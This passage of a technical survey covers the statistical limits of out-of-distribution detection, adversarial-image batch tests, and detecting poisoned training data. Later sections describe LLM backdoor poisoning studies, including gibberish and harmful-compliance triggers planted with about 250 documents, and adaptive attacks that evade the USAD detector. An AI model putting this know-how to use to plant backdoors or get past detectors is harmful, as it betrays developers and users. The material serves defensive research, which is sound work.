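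When the two distributions overlap, more reference data can't remove the errors on single inputs. Even a player who knows the exact distributions for both of the clinic's months misjudges at least ½ − ½TV of single records, or 42.5%. When a whole batch comes from one month, every record is evidence about which month that was, so 205 records bring the error down to 10%.

The 42.5% figure applies when half the inputs are unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a bound for any share w of unfamiliar inputs. If p is the familiar distribution and q the unfamiliar one, the lowest possible error is the sum, over all values, of the smaller of (1 − w)p and wq. Suppose last month's distribution is the familiar one and 10% of records come from this month's. The lowest error is then 10%, and the rule that achieves it calls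 every record familiar, so it detects none of the records from this month's distribution.

### Learning from familiar inputs alone

An OOD detector usually has less information than the manager, because its training data contain only familiar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, studies when a learner can succeed anyway. The learner receives n labelled examples from the familiar distribution, then must assign new familiar inputs to the right class and flag unfamiliar ones.

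Learnability is defined for a set of allowed pairs of distributions, one familiar and one outside, and a class F of rules. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error is at most e(n) above that of the best rule in F, where e(n) falls to zero as n grows. The same e(n) must hold for every allowed pair, as in PAC learning. It must also hold for every share w, because nobody knows how often unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

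This last requirement leads to a necessary condition. The training data contain no information about w, so the learner must return the same rule whether w is close to 0 or close to 1. In the first case almost all errors are on familiar inputs, and in the second almost all are on unfamiliar ones. A successful rule must therefore be close to the best on both kinds at once. Fang and colleagues express this as

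lowest error at share w = (1 − w) × lowest error on familiar inputs + w × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs.

Different rules may achieve the two minima on the right-hand side. If F contains "accept everything" and "flag everything", both minima are zero. For the clinic at w = ½, the left-hand side is 0.425, so the condition fails. Detection is then not learnable, even if both distributions are known exactly and only w is unknown. The best rule accepts every record when w is 0.1 and flags every record when w is 0.9, so no single rule is best for both values.

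Any overlap has this effect if F contains a rule that is never wrong on familiar inputs and another that is never wrong on unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that if every pair of distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any class with more than one way of dividing familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a learner who knows w in advance can sometimes succeed despite overlap. Success here only means doing nearly as well as the best rule, which for the clinic at w = ½ is wrong 42.5% of the time.

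Researchers often avoid choosing w by reporting the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random familiar input a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. The 2024 paper adds impossibility results for the AUC, because the best ranking still depends on the outside distribution. Suppose the familiar records follow last month's percentages. If every unfamiliar record is an infection, ranking infections lowest gives an AUC of 0.95. If every unfamiliar record is a check-up, ranking check-ups lowest gives 0.80. If half are infections and half are check-ups, the best ranking gives 0.825. This is below 0.875, the average of the other two, so no single ranking is best for both infections and check-ups. The training data are the same in all three cases, so no learner can return the best ranking for each.

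### Why separate distributions are not enough

Out-of-distribution detection can be hard to learn even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap. Their supports (roughly, the sets of values they can produce) are then disjoint, so TV is 1 and someone who knew both distributions would never make a mistake.

Suppose the clinic's familiar visits are spread evenly over all but one of its million codes, and every unfamiliar record has the remaining code. After 500,000 training records, about 61% of the codes have not appeared. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that accepts unseen codes is wrong 50% of the time, because it accepts every unfamiliar record. A detector that flags unseen codes is wrong about 30% of the time, because it also flags 61% of familiar records. A batch of inputs makes the problem easy, because two unfamiliar records always share a code, while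 two familiar records share one in only about one in a million pairs.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove more generally that if any set of codes may be the familiar ones, a learner with one training example for every three codes has an expected error of at least min{w, (1 − w)/2} on some allowed pair. For a million codes and w = ½, 333,000 examples therefore can't guarantee an expected error below 25%.

The number of training examples must grow in proportion to k, the number of codes. A detector that accepts only codes it has seen gives a matching upper bound. For a code with probability p, the chance that it is absent from n training records and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. The sum over all k codes is at most k/(en), so 3.7 million records keep the expected share of familiar inputs that the detector flags below 10%. By comparison, a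 two-sample test for distributions with no overlap needs on the order of k^(2/3) records from each side, or 10,000 with constants left out.

When inputs can take infinitely many values, no number of examples is enough. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a second case, they avoid a gap of length 1/100,000, and every unfamiliar input equals one number inside that gap. A thousand training examples from the first case have a 99% chance of all missing the gap, and then they look the same as examples from the second. If the learner takes more examples, a smaller gap causes the same problem. To be safe against every possible gap, a detector would have to flag nearly all inputs between 0 and 1, including the familiar ones.

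Garov and Chaudhuri show that for every learner, there is a pair of distributions with disjoint supports on which the learner's expected error is at least w(1 − w). This bound is 25% at w = ½ and 9% at w = 0.1, only slightly below the 10% error of accepting everything without training.

A finite VC dimension isn't enough to make OOD detection learnable. The pairs in this proof need only rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. That class has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it rejects two numbers. It would be easy to learn from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One unfamiliar example would reveal the excluded number, and if none turned up in a long run of examples, unfamiliar inputs would be too rare to matter. An OOD learner is trained only on familiar examples, so the absence of unfamiliar ones doesn't mean they will be rare later.

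This example disproves a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if F has a finite VC dimension and contains a rule that is close to the best on both kinds of input. A finite VC dimension can even be an obstacle, since such a class may be too limited to separate every allowed pair. But a larger class would not solve the problem of the gap, because Garov and Chaudhuri's learner may already return any rule.

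### Accepting only what must be familiar

Fang and colleagues use a form of uniform learnability, in which one sample bound covers all allowed pairs. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability. There, the learner must still reach the chosen accuracy and confidence and eventually stop drawing examples, but the number it draws may depend on the distribution, with no upper limit that holds for all distributions.

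Their main method lists every allowed pair that could have produced the training examples. It accepts an input only if none of the outside distributions in those pairs could produce it. Suppose the familiar training temperatures are 36.5, 37.0 and 37.5, and the learner knows that unfamiliar temperatures are always more than half a degree from any familiar one. The learner can then accept everything from 36.0 to 38.0.

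This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, so its only mistakes are familiar inputs that it flags. The learner can measure these on fresh familiar examples and stop when they are rare enough. Whether they ever become rare depends on what the learner may assume:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
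| Disjoint supports, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, a convex familiar region, and a density for familiar inputs | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum width |

In the third row, "smooth" means that the density at two points differs by at most C times a power of the distance between them, where C and the power are known. If the outside density is smooth, it must be small near every familiar input, because it is zero at the input itself. In one dimension, with C and the power both equal to 1, the interval within 0.1 of a familiar input contains at most 1% of the outside distribution. The learner can therefore accept a small neighbourhood of each training example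 at little risk. If the familiar density is smooth instead, the learner accepts regions where training examples are dense. In both cases, familiar and outside inputs may be arbitrarily close to each other.

A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the familiar region is convex, the learner can safely accept the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In one dimension the hull is the interval from the lowest example to the highest, and it works uniformly. The hull can fail in two dimensions. If nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the hull is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the detector flags almost every new familiar input.

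This cannot happen if the familiar distribution has a density, because the edge of a convex region then has probability zero. The hull eventually covers nearly all of the distribution, but the number of examples this takes depends on how much probability lies close to the edge. Garov and Chaudhuri analyse this number using the fact that a point lies outside the hull only if some halfspace bounded by a plane through the point contains no training example. Because halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, about d/λ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to put at least one in every halfspace with probability above λ. Uniform learning still fails because the familiar distribution may be concentrated near the corners of a polygon with far more corners than there are examples. A corner with no example near it may be familiar or unfamiliar, just like an unseen code.

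### How the number of examples grows with dimension

For supports more than τ apart, the proof of uniform learnability also gives a sample size. Suppose the familiar region is at most R wide. It then lies within a distance R of the first training example, and the learner can cover this larger area with cubes of side τ/√d. Any two points in such a cube are at most τ apart, so once a cube contains a training example, the detector accepts all of it. The number of cubes is at most

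M = (2√d · R/τ)^d.

Let a be the error the learner may make on familiar inputs. Cubes that each have probability below a/M can together contribute less than a, so the learner can ignore them. Each of the others escapes N examples with probability at most e^(−aN/M). There are at most M of them, so the probability of missing any is at most M e^(−aN/M). Setting this equal to δ gives N = (M/a) ln(M/δ). (The published formula has ln(M/a) instead, but this is what the proof's own inequality gives.) For a region ten times as wide as the gap, with a = δ = 0.1:

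| Dimension d | Cubes M | Training examples N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,060 |
| 2 | 800 | 72,000 |
| 3 | 42,000 | 5.4 million |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 10²³⁰ | 10²³⁴ |

A better method could reduce these numbers, but they would still grow exponentially with the dimension. A region ten times as wide as the gap has room for about 5^d points that are more than τ apart. Each of these points may be familiar or unfamiliar, so the bound for codes applies. There are about ten million such points in ten dimensions and about 10⁷⁰ in a hundred. Even in ten dimensions, three million examples can't guarantee an error below 25% at w = ½.

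The number of recorded coordinates matters less if familiar inputs fill only a few dimensions. The learner then needs samples only from the cubes that contain familiar inputs, as in the two-sample test that counts observations in cells. Many practical detectors measure distances between features that a trained network extracts from inputs, rather than between raw pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that familiar and unfamiliar inputs may be well separated in that feature space.

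### Other conditions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues find several more conditions under which a learner can succeed. One applies when the number of possible inputs is finite and the distributions don't overlap. In that case, if there is one familiar class and F contains "accept everything", detection is learnable exactly when F also contains every other rule, except perhaps "flag everything". This result assumes that for each input, F has some rule that flags it. The clinic's codes fit this case, since any set of codes might be familiar.

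They prove a similar result for fully connected neural networks, including common detectors that flag an input when a score is low, such as the probability the network gives to its most likely class. When the supports are assumed only to be disjoint, some network size makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition in principle, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28-by-28-pixel images with 256 brightness levels, so a sample size proportional to that number would be impractical.

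Another condition is that the familiar distribution belongs to a finite list, which Fang and colleagues compare to the few standard data sets on which researchers develop detectors. With enough examples, a learner can work out which distribution on the list they came from. If inputs come from a bounded region, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has a rule that is nearly the best for it and for every outside distribution allowed with it. The excess error then falls almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The number of examples needed must still depend on how similar the distributions on the list are, and a hospital's future patients may not match any distribution on the list.

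A third condition is that an equal mixture of the two distributions has a density between 1/b and b, for some constant b, throughout a space of finite volume. Wherever the density of familiar inputs is zero, the density of unfamiliar ones must then be at least 2/b. The learner can therefore look for the rule that accepts the training examples and as little additional volume as possible. This works if F contains a perfect rule for every allowed pair of distributions and has limited complexity, as measured by an extension of VC dimension to several classes.

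The condition excludes the gap example, where all unfamiliar inputs were concentrated at a single number, and an attacker who can concentrate unfamiliar inputs wherever the detector is weakest. For the neural networks above, with one familiar class, Fang and colleagues show that detection can be learned if and only if a perfect rule exists.

### When unlabelled data contain unfamiliar inputs

A learner can do better if it sees unfamiliar inputs, even without knowing which ones they are. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, consider a learner with two data sets. One contains only known categories, and the other is an unlabelled mixture in which a share w of the inputs comes from new categories. They aim to guarantee that the learner detects a chosen share of the unfamiliar inputs, such as 95%, while keeping false alarms low.

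Suppose a detector gives each input a score that tends to be higher for unusual inputs, and w, the share of unfamiliar inputs in the mixture, is 0.1. At some cut-off, the detector flags 5% of the clean data and 14% of the mixture. It also flags 5% of the familiar inputs in the mixture, which account for 4.5 of the 14 percentage points. The other 9.5 points must come from the unfamiliar 10% of the mixture, so the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs.

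Dividing by w magnifies sampling errors. With w = 0.1, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that about 316,000 inputs in each data set are enough to estimate the detection rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. With w = 0.01, the number rises to about 35 million. The guarantee holds for all cut-offs at once, so the analyst can choose the cut-off afterwards. The dimension of the inputs doesn't matter, provided the analyst fixed the scoring rule beforehand using other data.

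The value of w matters more. If the analyst believes w is 0.2 when it is 0.1, the same percentages give an estimated detection rate of 50%. The analyst would then lower the cut-off, which catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. Understating w is more dangerous because it makes the detection rate look higher than it is.

The guarantee covers only the detection rate, so it doesn't conflict with the lower bound on error for overlapping distributions. If the scores carry no information, the detector can catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs only by also flagging 95% of familiar ones. Liu and colleagues note that the share of unfamiliar inputs may change after training, but those inputs must still come from the same outside distribution. A detector calibrated on a mixture containing images from one new scanner has no guarantee for images from a different new scanner.

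### Detecting altered images in batches

Batch tests can work with very small samples when the analyst knows what kind of change to look for. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images and compares each batch of incoming images with it. A permutation test limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

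Earlier tests of this kind mostly used MMD, and their detection rates fall quickly as batches get smaller. Zhou and colleagues found that the spread of the classifier's features often differs between altered and clean images. They measure a sample's spread as the average similarity of an image to itself minus the average similarity between different images. Their first statistic is the squared difference between the two samples' spreads.

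This statistic is useful only when the attack changes the spread, so it misses some differences that MMD detects. In the earlier example with six temperatures, both months have a spread of 1 − 0.79 = 0.21, so the statistic is zero, although the estimate of MMD² was 0.83.

The second statistic measures sensitivity to noise. Zhou and colleagues add random noise to each image several times and record how its features vary. They reason that altered images tend to lie near the boundary between two classes and that their features change less predictably. They then use MMD to compare this variation between the batch and the reference set. USAD combines the two statistics, weighting them to account for their correlation on clean data.

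The main experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs and a ResNet-18 network. The attack could change each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range. The table gives the detection rates over 1,000 repetitions.

| Test | 10 images, all altered | 50 images, all altered | 50 images, 20 altered | 50 images, 10 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on the classifier's features | 29% | 83% | 20% | 5% |
| Several MMD kernels combined | 75% | 100% | 27% | 7% |
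| Spread alone | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 78% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% |

On entirely clean batches, these four tests raised false alarms between 3.8% and 6% of the time. Ten images were enough for the spread test because the attack changed a single, easily measured quantity. The sample sizes in the theory are much larger because they must be enough to detect even the hardest difference of a given size, which might not affect the spread at all.

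An attacker who knows the test can exploit this. Zhou and colleagues also tried attacks that fool the classifier but keep the test statistic low. With ten altered images, the detection rate of the spread test fell from 100% to 19%, and with 50 images it was still only 61%. Sensitivity to noise was harder to hide, and the detection rate of the test based on it fell only from 49% to 39% with ten images. USAD still detected 82% of batches of ten and nearly all batches of twenty. The combination therefore protects better against an informed attacker, but it detects fewer batches in which most images are clean.

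Clean images in a batch make the altered ones harder to detect, just as genuine answers make it harder to detect a language model that handles only some requests. A larger batch helps, but the defender then waits longer for a result. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a system that checks 1,000 clean batches a day will raise about 50 false alarms a day. A harmless change, such as different lighting, can also set off the test. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the altered images, so Zhou and colleagues propose passing suspicious batches to other defences or to a human.

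### Why detectors do well on benchmarks

OOD detectors for single inputs often perform well on standard benchmarks, despite the impossibility results. Some benchmarks are easy by the theory's standards, such as training a network on CIFAR-10 and testing whether it flags handwritten digits. The two kinds of image differ in content and style, so their supports are plausibly some distance apart. Fang and colleagues show that if they are, a detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds, given enough data and a bounded set of possible inputs.

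The weak point of this explanation is its assumption of "enough data". CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, while the covering argument requires about 10²⁰ examples even in ten dimensions. A guarantee that holds only in the limit doesn't explain good results with 50,000 images. The network's features may vary in only a few important directions, which would greatly reduce the number of cubes, but none of these theorems shows that training produces such features. Fang and colleagues' results for neural networks likewise prove that a successful algorithm exists, but not that ordinary training is one.

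The choice of test cases probably explains this better. Learnability requires success on every allowed pair of distributions, including the worst pair for the chosen algorithm, whereas a benchmark uses a few pairs that researchers fixed in advance. A detector that looks for black backgrounds could separate handwritten digits from photographs almost perfectly, yet it would not flag X-rays from a new scanner. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that a theory based on average performance over many pairs would be more favourable. They acknowledge that their results don't yet explain why practical detectors succeed across different applications.

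Benchmarks are harder when the unfamiliar images more closely resemble the training images. In one, a network trained on CIFAR-10 must flag images from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in a hundred other categories. If the two distributions overlap, the necessary condition may fail, and Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether detection is feasible in such cases. Some methods do better by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs. These examples give the learner the information that the impossibility proofs assume it lacks, but they help only if they resemble later inputs.

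Garov and Chaudhuri also propose giving the detector a batch of unlabelled inputs when it is in use. The detector could use the batch to estimate how many inputs are unfamiliar and, as with the missing code, to find values that occur suspiciously often. Many practical methods already use test data in this way. No one yet knows how much it improves the guarantees for single inputs.

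## How many samples it takes to notice poisoned training data

A test can also examine the data on which a developer is about to train a model. Developers collect much of this data from websites and contractors they don't control, and an attacker who can alter some of the examples can change what the model learns. Attackers often use this data poisoning to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. Pichler and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises stop signs but mistakes one with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign.

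Ordinary test inputs don't carry the trigger, so they are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The developer can instead look for poisoned examples by comparing N training examples with a clean reference set. The N required depends mainly on the fraction γ of the training set that is poisoned and on how closely the poisoned examples resemble clean ones.

### Poisoned data as a mixture

Let p be the distribution of clean examples and q the distribution of poisoned ones, and suppose the attacker replaces each training example with probability γ. The training set then comes from the mixture (1 − γ)p + γq. The probability of any event S under this mixture differs from its clean probability by γ(q(S) − p(S)), so

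TV(clean, mixture) = γ · TV(p, q).

Suppose 1% of the clinic's records are false, and all the false ones are filed as infections. Infections make up 10% of genuine records, so the TV distance between false and genuine records is 0.9. The distance between the clinic's files as a whole and genuine records is 1% of that, or 0.009. In general, poisoning a fraction γ of the data moves the training distribution by at most γ, even if the poison has nothing in common with clean data.

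A developer who knows nothing about q can use an identity or closeness test with ε = γ · TV(p, q). If there are a million codes, 1% of the examples are poisoned, and p and q don't overlap, then ε = 0.01 and the formula for either test gives about 10 million examples, ignoring constant factors.

Statisticians call this mixture Huber's contamination model. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) explains why contaminated data alone can't show what clean data look like. If q is arbitrary, no method can guarantee estimating even the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian with an error below the order of γ, however many observations it has. If the contamination consists only of shifted copies of the clean distribution, any accuracy η is possible, but for Gaussian data the number of observations needed grows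 exponentially in (γ/η)². A reference set removes this difficulty if it really is clean.

### From 1/γ to 1/γ²

A developer who knows both p and q needs the fewest examples. Up to a constant factor, that number is one over the squared Hellinger distance between p and the mixture, a classical formula that Vallinayagam and colleagues restate.

If the poison never resembles clean data, a single poisoned example is enough to detect it. Suppose the false records all carry a fifth heading that the clinic doesn't use. The chance that N records include no false ones is about e^(−γN), so 3/γ records give a 95% chance of finding one, as with the never-heads coin and the 1% coin. The squared Hellinger distance is 2 − 2√(1 − γ), which is about γ when γ is small.

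No detector can do much better. Pichler and colleagues apply the Neyman–Pearson bound to the whole training set and find that the average of the two error probabilities is at least ½ − ½γN · TV(p, q). Since TV(p, q) is at most 1, reducing this average to 10% takes at least 0.8/γ examples.

If the false records look like genuine infections, no single record proves anything. The poison only makes infections slightly more common. When q is not much larger than p at any value, the squared Hellinger distance is approximately

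(γ²/4) Σ(q − p)²/p.

The sum is the χ² divergence of q from p, which is 9 for the false infections. With γ = 1%, the formula gives about 4,400 records. That many genuine records would include about 440 infections, give or take 20, and the poison adds 40 more.

Poison that never resembles clean data needs to appear only a few times to be noticed, no matter how large the training set is. For poison that overlaps with clean data, N must be at least of order 1/γ², so the number of poisoned examples, γN, must be at least of order √N. A count over N clean examples varies by about √N by chance, and the poison has to change it by more than that. This takes about 100 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, and about 10,000 in a set of 100 million.

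### Poison that is only somewhat unusual

Much real poison probably falls between these extremes. Suppose a detector gives every training example a strangeness score. Clean examples have scores from the standard normal distribution, while poisoned examples have scores from the same bell curve shifted up by μ. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study this problem for very small poisoned shares. They write

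γ = N^(−b) and μ = √(2r ln N),

with b between ½ and 1 and r between 0 and 1. The number of poisoned examples, N^(1−b), is then below √N. There is a sharp boundary for r, which depends on b:

- b − ½, if b is at most ¾
- (1 − √(1 − b))², if b is above ¾

As N grows, the sum of the best test's two error probabilities approaches 0 if r is above the boundary and 1 if r is below it. Yuri Ingster found this boundary first, and Jin later found it independently, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021).

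Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives about √N · e^(−μ²/2) when μ is at most half of √(2 ln N), and N^((1−√r)²) when it is larger. For a million training examples, with constants and logarithmic factors left out:

| Shift μ, in standard deviations | Poisoned examples needed for detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 610 |
| 2 | 140 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

The χ² divergence between the two bell curves is e^(μ²) − 1, so the expression for small shifts agrees with the Hellinger formula. For larger shifts, the χ² divergence comes mostly from scores so high that the sample will contain few, if any, of them, so relying on it underestimates how many samples detection takes.

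Detection near the boundary depends on which scores the test uses. Suppose 250 of the million examples are poisoned and μ is 2.5. The poison raises the sum of all the scores by 625, but that sum varies by about 1,000 by chance. A test that uses only the highest score, with a 5% false alarm rate, detects the poison a little under half the time. Counting the scores above 4 works much better. Clean data produce about 32 of them, give or take 6, and the poison adds about 17. Donoho and Jin show that, for small shifts, the most informative threshold as N grows is around 2μ. Scores that high are rare among poisoned examples but even rarer among clean ones.

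Donoho and Jin's higher criticism test reaches the same boundary as the best test for known γ and μ, but the developer doesn't have to know either value or the best cut-off. The test turns each score into a p-value, the chance that a clean example would score at least as high. For every level t up to some limit, it subtracts t from the share of p-values below t, divides the difference by √(t(1 − t)/N), and takes the largest result. The name comes from John Tukey, who told his students in 1976 about a researcher who found 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

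Its weakness is that the developer must know the distribution of clean scores very precisely. If clean examples score above 4 just 50% more often than the bell curve predicts, the million examples will include 16 extra high scores, almost exactly as many as 250 poisoned examples would add. To check for this, the developer needs a clean reference set about as large as the training set.

The theory extends beyond bell curves with the same spread. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that the boundary changes markedly when the unusual scores also have a different spread. *Signal detection via Phi-divergences for general mixtures* (2018) builds on a method by Cai and Wu that calculates the boundary for many other distributions of unusual scores. Beyond the boundary, no test based on the scores works.

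### Backdoors from 250 documents

An attacker may need very few poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the number hardly depends on the size of the training set. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a fixed number of poisoned examples made up a smaller share of a larger model's training data.

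The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size.

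Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

If 250 documents are always enough, then γ is 250/N and shrinks as the training set grows. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Assuming that clean documents are equally long, the sample sizes for detection are as follows, with constants left out:

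| Training set | Documents N | Poisoned share γ | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even size | 62,500 | 0.4% | 250 | 62,500 |
| 600-million-parameter model | 7.1 million | 0.0035% | 29,000 | 820 million |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 155 million | 0.00016% | 620,000 | 380 billion |

Poison that never resembles clean text is detectable in a training set of any size, because 1/γ is only N/250. Poison that overlaps with clean text is detectable only if 1/γ² is at most N, so N can be at most 250², or 62,500. The largest training set would have to contain about 12,400 overlapping documents before they could be detected, about fifty times the 250 used in the attack.

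The results for strangeness scores are less discouraging. For 250 poisoned documents to be detectable, their scores must be about 2.2 standard deviations above average in the smaller of the two real training sets and 2.8 in the larger. A scoring rule that separates poisoned from clean documents reasonably well can therefore still detect the poison after a large increase in clean data.

The poisoned documents in this study were close to the easiest kind to notice, since random gibberish is unlike almost all ordinary text. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a backdoor if they blended in with ordinary text. But Souly and colleagues report that other researchers have used writing style or sentence structure as triggers, so a backdoor doesn't have to depend on a strange phrase.

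A short fixed trigger is much easier to detect, even if the developer doesn't know what it is. Suppose every poisoned document contains the same sequence of three tokens, from a vocabulary of 200,000, so there are 8 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences. If the reference set also has N documents, then with 95% confidence every sequence missing from it has at most a 40/N chance of appearing in a clean document. Such a sequence should appear in no more than about 40 clean training documents, so one that appears in 250 stands out however large N is. This calculation treats documents as independent, but people copy text from one web page to another, and a name that nobody wrote about last year may now be on thousands of pages.

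These calculations also assume that the clean part of the training set has exactly the same distribution as the reference set. Two clean collections of web text from different months almost certainly differ by more than 0.00016% in TV. A test of exact equality would then detect a difference even without any poison, and a test tolerant enough to allow for such differences would also fail to detect the poison.

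### Limits of the constant count

The near-constant count may not hold for more complicated behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports attempts to plant one such behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. When poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Even the smaller share is about three times the share that was enough to make the 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

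Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a limited test they ran, the backdoors from the first stage of training did not persist.

In other attacks, the effect depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poisoned posts in public discussions that made models favour one of two alternatives. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. Training the models to follow instructions reduced the effect, proportionally more in larger models.

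Such posts probably overlap with ordinary discussion far more than gibberish does, so the 1/γ² estimate applies. But if the attacker has to maintain a fixed share of the training set, a larger set helps the developer. If that share is 0.01%, 1/γ² is 100 million examples, and a developer who knows p and q has enough data to notice the poisoning in any training set larger than that.

### Four detectors with increasing knowledge

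Pichler and colleagues study what error a detector can guarantee against any poison, including poison designed to defeat it. In their model, a fair coin decides whether the training set is clean or comes from the mixture, and the detector must work out which. They say a detector has guarantee *a* if its average error is at most *a* for every pair of p and q with a TV distance of at least 1 − β. A small β means that clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap, which should favour the detector.

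They compare four types of detector:

| Detector | Information available | Corresponding problem |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model and m₁ clean examples | Finding a backdoor in a model |
| Type 1 | The training set and m₁ clean examples | Two-sample testing |
| Type 2 | The training set and the clean distribution p | Identity testing |
| Type 3 | The training set, p and the poison distribution q | Testing between two known distributions |

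Each type can do everything the types above it in the table can do. A developer who has the training set can train the model, and one who knows p can generate clean examples. Any limit on Type 2 detectors therefore also applies to Types 0 and 1, no matter how many clean examples they have. The 0.8/γ bound for developers who know both distributions applies to all four types.

A Type 0 detector may lose a lot of information, because training reduces the data to a set of parameters. Small amounts of poison hardly affect the model's performance on clean inputs, so measuring that performance is a weak test. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that if the training objective is smooth and training reaches its optimum, the loss on clean data generally rises in proportion to γ². Without poison, the parameters are at the lowest point of the loss,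 so moving them slightly barely raises it. For γ = 0.00016%, γ² is about 3 in a trillion.

In experiments with language models, Halder and colleagues found that the rise followed other powers of γ, and that the power changed with model size and training time. In their theory, these powers come from rare, extreme examples in the data and from training that stops before reaching the optimum. They poisoned a larger share of the data than backdoor attacks need and did not plant backdoors, so their experiments can't show how visible a backdoor is. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model directly with a clean one and found that accuracy on eight standard benchmarks differed by at most one percentage point.

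### A lower bound that grows with the number of possible values

For data with k possible values, Pichler and colleagues prove that a Type 2 detector with an average error of at most a needs

N ≥ ½ ln(2a) + √(¼(ln(2a))² + (βk − 1) ln(1/(2a))).

The bound is about 1.27√(βk) when βk is large and a is 0.1. The paper evaluates the bound for several standard data sets with a = 0.1 and β = 0.001. For images, k counts every possible combination of pixel values.

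| Data set | Possible values k | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |
| MNIST in pure black and white | 10²³⁶ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| Adult, census records | 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease, patient records | 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Iris, flower measurements | 2.2 million | 60 |

The proof uses the birthday argument again. Clean examples are spread evenly over all k values. The attacker picks a secret list of βk values at random and draws every poisoned example from it. The list covers at most a share β of the values, so the TV distance between clean and poisoned examples is at least 1 − β. But as long as no value on the list comes up twice, a detector that is given p but not the list can't distinguish the poisoned examples from clean ones.

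The bound keeps growing with k, so when the data can take infinitely many values, for any fixed N, every Type 2 detector does essentially no better than a coin toss on some pair of distributions. This requires β to be above zero, because when β is zero the poison takes only values that clean data never take, and a detector that knows p can recognise them. The impossibility applies to a Type 1 detector even when β is zero, because it can't tell from its clean examples which of the infinitely many unseen values clean data can take.

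The published bound doesn't depend on γ, because the proof counts repeats among all N draws from the list, including those for examples that stay clean. Only the poisoned examples, about γN of them, use the list. Counting repeats among these alone raises the bound to about 1.27√(βk)/γ. For Iris with 10% poison, the bound rises from 60 flowers to about 600.

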